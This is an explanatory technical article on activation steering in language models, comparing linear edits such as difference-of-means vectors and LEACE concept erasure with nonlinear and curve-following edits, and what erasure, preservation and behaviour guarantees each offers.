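# Nonlinear activation steering: can it stay interpretable and keep formal guarantees?

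## Steering a model by editing its activations

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a third option for controlling a large language model, beside changing the input text and updating the parameters. The usual edit adds the same list of numbers at the same point in every run. This is simple enough that a person can see what changed, and researchers have proved properties of some edits of this kind. Richer edits, which follow curves or adapt to each input, may lose both advantages.

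### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each vector passes through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information from one token's vector to another's. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token's vector on its own.

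Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the earlier layers' updates. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

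An activation h is the vector at one layer for one token. To steer a model, an engineer picks a layer and some token positions, replaces h with an edited version at each, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The obvious first edit is to add a vector, since every layer already adds one to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues also point out that added information persists unless a later layer deletes it.

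### From two averages to a steering vector

Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to write more cheerfully. The common method, called difference of means, starts with two sets of texts, one cheerful and one gloomy. The engineer runs the model on both sets, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages them within each set, and subtracts the gloomy average from the cheerful one. The result is a steering vector v.

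Suppose, for example, that activations have only two dimensions. The cheerful texts give activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), with mean (5, 6), and the gloomy texts give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with mean (2, 2). The difference between the means is v = (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4), a vector of length 5.

The engineer can now add v to an activation h with a chosen strength α, so that h becomes h + αv. For example, a new activation h = (2, 1) moves to (5, 5) when α = 1 and to (3.5, 3) when α = ½. A negative α moves the activation in the opposite direction, towards gloom.

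The other standard edit, projecting out, removes the direction from the activation. Scaling v to length one gives u = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying h and u entry by entry and summing gives how far h extends along u, which is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2u from h leaves (0.8, −0.6), which extends zero along u. An activation of (4, 7) extends 8 along u, so subtracting 8u leaves (−0.8, 0.6). Addition moves every activation by the same amount, while projection removes however much each one extends along u. Neither edit changes the part of the activation at right angles to u.

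The subtraction captures every difference between the two sets. If the cheerful texts are also shorter, v will partly represent shorter length. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes this as contamination by other factors that co-occur in the data.

### Why directions should mean anything

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three ideas that share this name. The first is that the differences between matched pairs (woman minus man, queen minus king) all point in the same direction. The second is that a linear probe, a classifier that uses only a weighted sum of the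 activation's numbers, can detect the concept. The third, which steering relies on, is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

Linear edits follow from the hypothesis, which Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) writes as a sum, h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where each w is the direction of one concept and each x is how strongly that concept is present. Adding αw₁ changes the first term to (x₁ + α)w₁ and leaves the other terms unchanged. If the directions are perpendicular, projecting out w₁ sets x₁ to zero and also leaves the other terms unchanged. Neither edit requires knowing anything about the particular input.

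Independent concepts do not always have perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives a simple example with three concepts in two dimensions, where the directions cannot all be perpendicular. If they are 120 degrees apart, adding two units of the first lowers the reading along each of the others by one. Models seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so some interference is hard to avoid.

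Which directions count as perpendicular also depends partly on the choice of geometry. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch or skew the space of final-layer activations, compensate in the unembedding, and get exactly the same output probabilities. This changes the angles between directions, so training does not single out the ordinary geometry that most people use for projections.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some models appear to arrange in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute. Steering probably doesn't need the strong version. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that approximate or local linearity is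 already a useful basis for steering.

### What counts as nonlinear

A linear edit replaces the activation h with Ah + b, where the matrix A and the vector b are the same for all inputs. (The mathematical term is "affine", because of the b.) When the edit adds a steering vector, A is the identity matrix and b = αv. When it projects out the direction u, b is zero and A is the identity matrix minus uuᵀ, which in the example has rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). A nonlinear edit is one that doesn't fit this form for any choice of A and b.

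Even a simple edit along one fixed direction can be nonlinear. For example, a cap pulls an activation back to 3 if it extends more than 3 along u, and otherwise leaves it alone. A linear edit always sends the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their edited versions, but a cap doesn't always do this.

| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | (4, 7) becomes | Midpoint (3, 4) becomes | Midpoint of the two results |
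|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add v | (5, 5) | (7, 11) | (6, 8) | (6, 8) |
| Project out u | (0.8, −0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cap at 3 along u | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (1.8, 2.4) | (1.5, 2) |

An edit with a fixed direction v can still be nonlinear if its strength depends on the input. Such an edit changes the activation h to h + s(h)v, where s(h) is the strength for that input. The edit is linear exactly when s(h) is a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant. Projection meets this condition because the amount it subtracts is such a sum. Setting the strength with a threshold, switch or saturating curve makes the edit nonlinear.

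By this definition, some methods called linear are nonlinear. In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) always push activations along the direction of a linear toxicity probe. This edit is nonlinear because it caps the probe's estimate, pushing only far enough to bring it down to a threshold and not at all when it is already below. A mean shift that applies to only one class is also nonlinear. In *Steering*, Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii (2024) describe an edit that adds the difference of means to activations with the unwanted concept and leaves the others unchanged. Each branch is linear, but no single b describes the whole edit.

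A linear edit is sometimes enough for curved structure. If the seven weekdays sit evenly on a circle, a rotation by a seventh of a turn takes each day to the next, and a rotation is a linear map. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. In the Anthropic notes, Chris Olah makes a related distinction between whether a feature is one-dimensional and whether it combines with other features by addition. He considers addition the much deeper property.

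### Four checks

"Interpretable" and "guaranteed" are too vague to judge a method by. We can instead use one check for interpretability and three for guarantees.

An edit is *readable* if a person can say what it changed, by how much, and what it left alone. For example, they might say that every activation moved five units in the direction from the gloomy average to the cheerful one, and that its position at right angles to that line stayed the same. Whether an edit is readable is a matter of judgement, and even a linear edit can fail. If the steering vector v is half "cheerful" and half "short", describing the edit as a move toward "cheerful" is wrong even when the measured distances are correct.

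An *erasure guarantee* is a proof that a stated class of predictors cannot recover a concept from the edited activation. For example, it might prove that no linear predictor can achieve a lower error than one that ignores the activation. Researchers call such an activation guarded against that class. Adding a vector erases nothing, because both class means move together and stay (3, 4) apart. Projection leaves only the position along (0.8, −0.6), where the cheerful texts sit at 0.2 and 0.6 and the gloomy ones at −1.0 and 1.8. Both pairs average 0.4, so logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, fits these points best with a slope of zero. "Error" here has to mean the loss that the classifier minimises, not the number of mistakes, because a cut-off at zero would still sort three of the four texts correctly. The nonlinear rule "cheerful if between 0 and 1" gets all four right. As Loftus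 and colleagues note, matching the means protects against linear predictors but leaves nonlinear recovery open. An erasure guarantee therefore means little unless it names the class of predictors it covers.

Setting every activation to zero erases a concept, but it also erases everything else. A *preservation guarantee* is a proof that an edit keeps the information unrelated to the concept, either exactly or up to a bound. For example, projecting out u leaves every component perpendicular to u unchanged. People often use the distance an edit moves the activation as a proxy for the information lost, and several methods minimize the average squared distance. The proxy is rough because a long move can be harmless. Adding (300, 400) moves an activation very far but loses no information, since subtracting it restores the original. A short move may still destroy a distinction that later layers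 need.

A *behaviour guarantee* is a proof about what the model does after the edit, at later layers or in its output. Park and colleagues prove that if the male-to-female concept has a direction by their definition, adding that direction to the final activation raises the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "king" against the French "roi". Lee and colleagues stress that this result covers only the last layer, just before the unembedding.

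*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why this does not automatically hold at later layers. Adding v at one layer does not just add v, or some simple function of v, to the activation several layers later. Every layer in between responds nonlinearly to its changed input, so its own contribution to the sum changes too. For the same reason, Cheng and colleagues' proof that the edited activation at each layer lands on the permitted side of a probe applies to the text only if the probe has found the right boundary.

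### What more expressive edits put at risk

The expressiveness of a family of edits is the range of changes it can make. For activations with d entries, adding a fixed vector has d free parameters, and a general linear edit, which applies a matrix and adds a vector, has d² + d. A large enough neural network that computes a new shift for each activation h can approximate practically any change.

A model may represent the same concept differently in different contexts, in which case no single steering vector suits all of them. *MetaSteer* (2026) therefore computes the edit from the context. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the edit in transformed coordinates, which are meant to follow the shape of the activations more closely than a straight line can.

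Most of the results of the four checks above depended on A and b being fixed. A person could look at v once and know the edit for every input, and the class means coincided after projection because the same matrix acted on both classes. If the shift differs for each activation, understanding the edit for one input no longer explains the edit for the next, and any proof has to cover the whole rule that generates the shifts.

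A more expressive edit can also keep information that a linear edit would destroy. On the four toy points, the only linear edit that stops every possible classifier from telling cheerful texts from gloomy ones sends all activations to a single point. A nonlinear edit can instead apply the projection and then clamp the remaining position to the range from 0.2 to 0.6. The cheerful and gloomy texts then occupy the same two positions, and low positions stay separate from high ones. It is much less clear whether a similar edit would work with thousands of dimensions and unseen data. So for each kind of nonlinear edit, the question is which of the four checks still hold and what one has to assume about the model to prove it.

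## What linear edits guarantee and where the guarantees stop

Any nonlinear edit has to be judged against linear edits that already have exact theorems. The most complete theorems concern erasure. In the example with four toy texts, projection gave both classes the same average position, so logistic regression could do no better than ignore the activation. Equal averages have this effect in any number of dimensions and for any data.

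### Equal means

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) study predictors that multiply the activation h by a matrix and add a constant to get one score per class. They assume that the loss, a penalty computed from the scores and the true class, is convex in the scores. This means that the loss for the average of two sets of scores is never more than the average of their two losses. Log loss and squared error are convex, but a count of mistakes isn't. Activations *linearly guard* a concept if, for every convex loss, no such predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, which gives the same scores for every h.

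Belrose and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when every class has the same mean activation. An equivalent condition is that every entry of h has zero covariance with the class label.

The first half of the proof covers the case where the class means are equal. Replacing each activation with its class mean cannot raise a linear predictor's expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the means are equal, every activation becomes the same vector and the predictor gives constant scores. For any linear predictor, some constant predictor therefore does at least as well. If the class means differ, adding a small linear term along their difference to the best constant predictor lowers the log loss, so no constant predictor is optimal.

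Suppose activations have one dimension x, with class 0 at −1 and +1 and class 1 at −3 and +3. Both class means are zero, so the activations linearly guard the class. A constant predictor that gives each class probability one half has a log loss of 0.69. The threshold rule "class 1 if x > 2" classifies three of the four points correctly. But the logistic predictor with score x − 2 has a log loss of 1.42, because it assigns a very low probability to the correct class at −3. Shrinking its scores towards zero lowers the loss towards 0.69 but never below it. The nonlinear rule "class 1 if |x| > 2" classifies all four points correctly.

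Accuracy can be far higher than this without breaking linear guardedness. For example, if class 0 has 100 points at 0 and class 1 has 99 points at +1 and one at −99, the class means are equal, but the threshold x > ½ classifies 199 of the 200 points correctly. Equal means rule out a perfect linear split, because a boundary that separated the classes would also separate their means. If guardedness is only approximate, even a perfect split is possible. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) describes a predictor that always gives the correct class a probability slightly above one half, so its accuracy is perfect although its loss is almost the same as a constant predictor's. Determining how well a linear classifier can sort inputs therefore requires measuring accuracy directly.

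### The smallest erasing edit

The covariance condition reduces erasure to linear algebra. Let C be the matrix of covariances between the entries of h and the class labels. A linear edit Ah + b changes C to AC, so the edited activations guard the concept exactly when A sends every column of C to zero. With two classes, every column is a multiple of δ, the difference between the class means, so A only has to send δ to zero. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix, so Belrose and colleagues look for the edit that moves the activations least on average.

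The answer has a closed form, which they call LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Write μ for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of h. Let W be the whitening matrix, the inverse square root of Σ, which rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions. Let P be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of WC. LEACE changes h to

h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where W⁺ undoes the whitening. If there are two classes and Σ is invertible, this simplifies to

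h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Every activation moves parallel to δ, so the part perpendicular to δ doesn't change. How far an activation moves depends on the correlations in the data. Suppose the cheerful texts are at (2, 1) and (0, −1) and the gloomy ones at (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ points along the first axis. The second coordinate averages 0 in both classes but correlates with the first.

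| Activation | Class | After projecting out δ | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | cheerful | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (0, −1) | cheerful | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| (0, 1) | gloomy | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (−2, −1) | gloomy | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared move | | 2 | 1 |

Both edits give the two classes the same mean. Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate to zero. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the second coordinate, which is the best linear guess at the first from information uncorrelated with the class. LEACE is also a projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, but it usually moves points at a slant to the surface where they land. It improves on orthogonal projection by choosing a different surface. Earlier work had assumed that the best eraser must be orthogonal, because an orthogonal projection gives the nearest point on a given surface.

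Among linear edits that guard the concept, LEACE minimises the average squared distance in every norm that comes from an inner product. This holds because a least-squares guess is the best one for each coordinate separately, so weighting some coordinates more heavily doesn't change the answer. The arbitrary choice of geometry that Park and colleagues identified therefore doesn't affect this result. However, LEACE is the smallest edit only among linear ones, and only by squared distance.

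Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to remove gender from the embeddings of BERT, an early language model, and part-of-speech information from larger models. In the larger models they edited every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They report that the models performed substantially better on their task than under other methods that also achieved linear guardedness. Editing a single layer would not have been enough, because later layers can make the concept linearly predictable again. In the one-dimensional example, an MLP layer can compute |x|, which puts class 0 at 1 and class 1 at 3, so a linear predictor can again distinguish the classes.

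### Moving one class onto the other

Erasure is often the wrong goal for steering. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, point out that a model that can no longer distinguish toxic from non-toxic text might produce toxic text more often. They look instead for the smallest linear map that moves the activations of one class onto those of a second class and leaves the second class unchanged.

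If the two classes only have to end up with the same mean, the best map adds μ₀ − μ₁ to every activation in class 1. This is the difference-of-means vector at strength one, so the result gives a theoretical justification for a method people were already using. The map also guarantees linear guardedness, because shifting class 1 alone is enough to make the means equal.

Singh and colleagues' other map also matches the covariances, assuming that both covariance matrices have full rank. They call it MiMiC (minimally modified counterfactuals). It changes each activation in class 1 to A(h − μ₁) + μ₀, where

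A = Σ₁^(−½) (Σ₁^(½) Σ₀ Σ₁^(½))^(½) Σ₁^(−½).

In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. In the example with class 0 at ±1 and class 1 at ±3, the ratio is 1/3, so MiMiC moves −3 to −1 and +3 to +1. The classes then occupy the same points, so no rule, including |x| > 2, can tell them apart. LEACE and mean matching would both leave this example unchanged because the means are already equal.

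If the classes' covariances match as well as their means, every product of two entries of h has the same average in each class. By the equal-means theorem, a predictor that uses a weighted sum of the entries and their pairwise products can't do better than a constant either. This is stronger than linear guardedness but usually falls short of full erasure. For example, a class split evenly between −1 and +1 has the same mean and variance as a class that is at 0 half the time and at √2 and −√2 a quarter of the time each, but checking whether x = 0 identifies half of the second class. If both classes are Gaussian, the mean and covariance determine the whole distribution, so MiMiC makes the classes identical. MiMiC is then also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other with the least average squared movement.

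Singh and colleagues tested the maps on gender bias in classifying professions, dialect bias in classifying sentiment, and toxic text generation, where they edited the last hidden layer at each step. They report that linear steering worked in all three.

Applying either map requires knowing which class an activation belongs to. Labels provide this in a fixed dataset, but while a model is generating text, something else has to identify the class, and the proofs assume that this identification is always correct. Both maps are nonlinear as a whole, like the one-class shift that Loftus and colleagues describe.

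### How a guarded concept comes back

The last step of a language model is a softmax, which turns scores for tens of thousands of tokens into probabilities. Ravfogel and colleagues show that this step can recover a linearly guarded concept. Some researchers had argued that it could not, because the scores are linear in the activation.

Suppose class A has activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class B has them at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both class means are (0, 0), so the activations linearly guard the class. Suppose also that a classifier has four output labels, with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each label's score is linear, but picking the highest score is a nonlinear step. The label with the highest score identifies the activation's quadrant, and each quadrant contains only one class, so anyone who sees the label knows the class.

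Their theorem generalises this example. It assumes that flat boundaries cut the space into regions and that each region contains only one class. Under these assumptions, some multiclass classifier with linear scores reveals the concept almost completely through its output, however well the activations guard it. This leak does not occur with only two output labels, at least for a simplified family of classifiers that can output only two fixed probabilities. If the guarding limits how much such a classifier can learn about the concept directly, the same limit applies to how much a two-label prediction reveals. This is because joining two such classifiers gives another classifier in the same family, which the guarding already covers.

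To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues projected gender out of BERT representations of short biographies. Linear models then predicted gender at most 2% more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. But a softmax classifier with four to eight labels, which they trained to leak gender, recovered it perfectly. Ordinary classifiers for pairs of professions leaked much less. The experiment shows what a later layer could do with a guarded activation, but not how often models do this without being trained to.

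Someone who knows something else about the input can also recover an erased concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers hospitals that want to share chest X-ray embeddings for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) without revealing whether the patient has a chest tube. In the paper's data, about 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without a tube.

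Suppose a linear score averages 1 on images with a pneumothorax and 0 on the rest, whether or not there is a tube. It then averages 0.88 on images with a tube and 0.11 on images without. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal, so the score has to depend on the tube even among patients with the same diagnosis. It might drop by 0.77 whenever there is a tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can use the score to learn about the tube.

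He and colleagues prove this in general. If the task and the concept are associated, no edit can linearly guard the concept both overall and within each task class, unless it destroys the linear signal for the task. Even without an association, LEACE can fail within task classes because it deletes a single direction for a two-valued concept, while the concept may shift activations in a different direction in each class.

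They tested this on 19,237 X-rays, using embeddings from RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. TC-LEACE, their own variant, deletes up to two directions to guard the concept within each diagnosis.

| Target | Classifier | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
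|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, diagnosis known | better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, diagnosis known | linear | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax | linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax | neural | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

A linear probe for the tube, fitted and tested on the same data used to fit LEACE, scored exactly 0.5. The equal-means theorem guarantees this score, so the test is no evidence of privacy. LEACE also made pneumothorax much harder for a linear classifier to detect. TC-LEACE recovered most of that loss, but it gives up guardedness overall to do so, and the neural attack works about as well against it as against LEACE.

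He and colleagues also ran LEACE on face images, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. On new images, linear attackers without access to the task label scored between 0.538 and 0.554 on average, depending on the model, and neural attackers scored between 0.863 and 0.903. The linear attackers score slightly above 0.5 because LEACE estimates the class means from a finite sample. After whitening, the squared error in the mean difference is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of samples. The same algebra applies to language-model activations, but these experiments don't measure how large the leaks would be there.

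### Many vectors, similar behaviour

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that a steering vector's effect on behaviour can't establish that the vector is the direction in which the model represents a concept. People often make this inference. For example, if adding v makes text more formal, they conclude that v is the direction in which the model represents formality.

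Steering with a vector v at a small strength α changes the output scores by roughly αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activation. If a nonzero vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then v + cv₀ changes the scores by the same amount as v to first order, for any number c. The proof assumes that the later layers are smooth, that steering has some effect, and that the linear approximation holds.

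The argument also requires a suitable v₀ to exist, and this seems to be its weakest part. J changes with the prompt, so a single v₀ has to work for all prompts. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so J need not send any direction to zero. As evidence that a suitable v₀ exists, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 directions over 200 prompts. But if each prompt contributes one activation, 200 prompts can't show more than 199 such directions in any model. Directions in which activations rarely vary may also differ from directions that have no effect on the later layers' output, and Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not directly verify the connection.

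Their behavioural tests don't depend on this. They computed difference-of-means vectors for five traits, such as formality and politeness, in the Llama model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Then they added random unit vectors orthogonal to v and scored the generated text with classifiers. The scores differed on average by 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations in the two models, below the 0.2 that they count as negligible. This is weak evidence if v is much longer than the random vectors. More surprisingly, the difference of means and the first principal component of the activations gave similar scores for sentiment in Llama (a gap of 0.19), although the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions (cosine −0.54).

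The raw output scores did change. In Qwen, adding an orthogonal vector of matched length to the formality vector moved the next-token scores by 40.9, while the formality vector alone had moved them by 43.7. The tests therefore show that many vectors produce text that a classifier rates alike, which is a much weaker result than identical outputs. Still, it means that "v is the formality direction" doesn't follow from "v makes text formal". This problem is worse for nonlinear maps.

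### Activations that no prompt produces

A context window has a limited length, so a model has finitely many possible prompts, and these produce finitely many activations at any given layer and position. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that if we add a steering vector to one of these activations, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero. Their result covers random steering vectors and difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two prompts in each set. Someone could choose a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations then almost surely diverge at the next.

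The proof assumes very smooth activation functions, such as tanh or GELU, and random initial weights followed by finitely many steps of gradient descent. It doesn't cover the rounding caused by storing a model at low precision. It also concerns only exact matches, so it would hold even for a shift of a billionth, which is too small to have a noticeable effect on later layers. It would be more useful to know whether steered activations come close to natural ones, but Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of that for later.

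The researchers used an algorithm called SipIt, which tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the given activation, then fixes that token and moves to the next position. On three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, SipIt recovered the original prompts from natural activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt and model. The nearest natural activations were some distance away and mostly still belonged to the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. When the researchers ran the model on the prompt reconstructed from these nearest matches, it behaved as if unsteered. The search considered only prompts of the same length as the original, so it doesn't rule out a close match from a longer one.

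The mismatch between steered and natural activations weakens any prediction about steered behaviour that is based on natural activations. A probe may correctly separate toxic from non-toxic text on activations from real prompts and still be wrong on steered activations. Nonlinear edits have the same problem of exact mismatch, because there are just as few prompts whose activations they could match. They might land closer to natural activations, but that needs to be measured.

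### How strength changes the output

People usually choose the steering strength α by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses its effect in a much simplified language model. Each context has its own freely trained vector, and one matrix turns that vector into scores for the next token. The analysis assumes that every token belongs to exactly one concept, that each context contains tokens from a single concept, and that the trained model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly.

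In this model, steering with a difference-of-means vector multiplies each token's probability by e^(αM), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here M is the token's average log probability after the positive contexts minus its average log probability after the negative ones.

For example, suppose "ecstatic" has M = 2 and a probability of 1%, "glad" has M = 1 and a probability of 9%, and the remaining tokens have M = 0. At α = 1, "glad" rises to 20%, and at α = 3 it reaches 27%. By α = 5 it has dropped to 6%, because "ecstatic" has risen to 94%. A token's probability rises as long as its M is above the current average, which increases with α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall like this, while target tokens with the highest M keep rising. The combined probability of the target concept always increases, along an S-shaped curve.

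They also prove that the cross-entropy, the model's average log loss on its training data, grows in proportion to α² when α is near zero. The linear term is zero because the trained model starts at the minimum of its loss. In this model, a small amount of steering therefore always makes the predictions slightly worse on average.

One of their results applies to full transformers. The residual stream carries αv to the end of the network, while the later layers normalise their inputs, which keeps their contributions bounded however large α becomes. As α grows, αv therefore dominates the sum. The final normalisation rescales that sum, so the scores approach those the model would compute from the normalised v alone, whatever the prompt was. This does guarantee behaviour, but only at strengths too large to be useful in practice.

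Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven language models and twelve concepts. Token probabilities rose and fell as predicted. Concept probability mostly followed an S-curve, except where strong steering made punctuation the most likely next token and the text degenerated. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose as the steering strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at large strengths, as the theorems predict.

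### Linear edits on the four checks

| Edit | What it does to an activation | Erasure guarantee | Preservation guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a fixed vector | same move for every input | none | complete, since subtracting the vector restores h |
| LEACE | moves along δ by a weighted sum of the entries of h | linear predictors under convex loss, on the fitting data | everything at right angles to δ |
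| Mean matching | same move for every input in one class | as for LEACE, if the class labels are right | reversible if the class is known |
| MiMiC | stretches and shifts one class | also covers pairwise products of entries | reversible if the class is known |

Linear edits do well on preservation, and they pass the erasure check if we state the class of predictors and the data. They can be read as geometric operations, although MiMiC's matrix can have millions of entries and few people would learn much by looking at it. Neither the erasure proofs nor behavioural tests can show whether the direction means what its label suggests.

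The guarantees for linear edits mostly fail the behaviour check. Apart from Park and colleagues' result for the final layer, the only guarantee here for a full transformer is the limit at extreme strengths. The obstacle is that later layers respond nonlinearly. They can also rebuild a concept that a linear edit had guarded, as the |x| example shows. Switching to a nonlinear edit therefore means losing exact statements about the edited layer, but the path from that layer to the output was already nonlinear.

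## Steering along curves

A fixed steering vector suits a concept only if the step from one value to the next has the same direction everywhere. The days of the week don't meet this condition because they are arranged in a circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) credits Engels and colleagues with finding this arrangement.

### When a fixed direction fails

Suppose the days sit evenly on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). The step from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Thursday is at (−0.90, 0.43), and adding the same step takes it to (−1.28, 1.22). This point lies well outside the circle, and its angle has moved about a third of a day back from Thursday toward Wednesday, instead of forward to Friday.

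Kantamneni and Tegmark found that numbers lie on a helix, a curve that climbs as it circles. As with the weekdays, adding a single fixed vector can't take every number to the next. Linear edits can still work on both shapes, though. The kind of rotation that advances the weekdays also works on an even helix when combined with a shift along the axis. Nonlinear edits become useful when a curve lacks this regularity.

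Steering vectors also fail for ordinary behaviours. Tan and colleagues found that vectors with the intended effect on average can have no effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes separated well along the steering vector.

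Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate representations that are often nonlinear. The weekday circle would produce this pattern, because its steps point in different directions. But noisy data or pairs that differ in several ways at once would produce it too, so we can't tell from the correlations whether the representation is curved.

### Straight and curved paths

In a simple example, a concept's values run from 0 to 90 degrees around a unit circle, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Halfway along the straight path, the activation is at (0.5, 0.5). Halfway along the curve, it is at (0.71, 0.71). Both midpoints are correctly at 45 degrees, but the one on the straight path is inside the circle, only 0.71 from the centre. Both paths end at (0, 1), so the choice between them affects only the points in between.

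Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, near the output, and fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined cubic pieces, through the averages.

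To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with successive points on either the spline or the straight line. Along the spline, probability moved through the intermediate days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single concept value. They also fitted a curve through the model's natural output distributions and measured how far each path strayed from it. The spline stayed 2.6 to 3.0 times closer to this curve than the straight line did, depending on the concept.

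They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths resembled the spline more than the straight line. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the spline and 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, both matches were weaker, at 0.47 and 0.24.

Straight-line steering can also distort a prediction while getting its mean right. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a model's predictions over numbers follow a bell curve, and the aim is to move the mean from 300 towards 700. By the time straight-line steering had moved the mean to 500, the predictions were much more spread out. Steering along the curve formed by the activations moved the mean and kept the spread close to its original value.

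A spline can join any set of points, so a smooth path through known points doesn't show that the points in between represent anything. Gupta and colleagues tested this for weekdays by steering the same Llama model at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day and then changed quickly between days, so moving steadily around the circle changed the output in seven steps. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The smoothness therefore seems to depend on steering close to the output, where few later layers remain to amplify or suppress the change.

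The researchers then looked for something that the gaps between days could represent, such as the time of day. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length off the circle, along a direction linked to early and late times, changed it by one to two hours.

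Another candidate was uncertainty between two days, but evenly split prompts moved the activation along one day's radius towards the centre, not around the circle towards the other day. This also weakens the case against straight paths, because it means some natural activations lie well inside the circle.

In 32,799 excerpts of web text, activations for the same day were widely scattered. Most of this scatter came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days by roughly the same vector. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, the activations formed seven clusters with few points between them. They caution that the names of the days account for much of the step pattern in the outputs, and that a concept with seven discrete values may be unusually prone to steps.

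Steering along a curve offers little for weekdays. Moving all the way from Monday's average to Thursday's adds the ordinary difference of means, whatever the path. The curve matters only at partial strengths, which seem to have no meaning between neighbouring days. Ages are a better case for curved steering because there are many real ages between 36 and 91.

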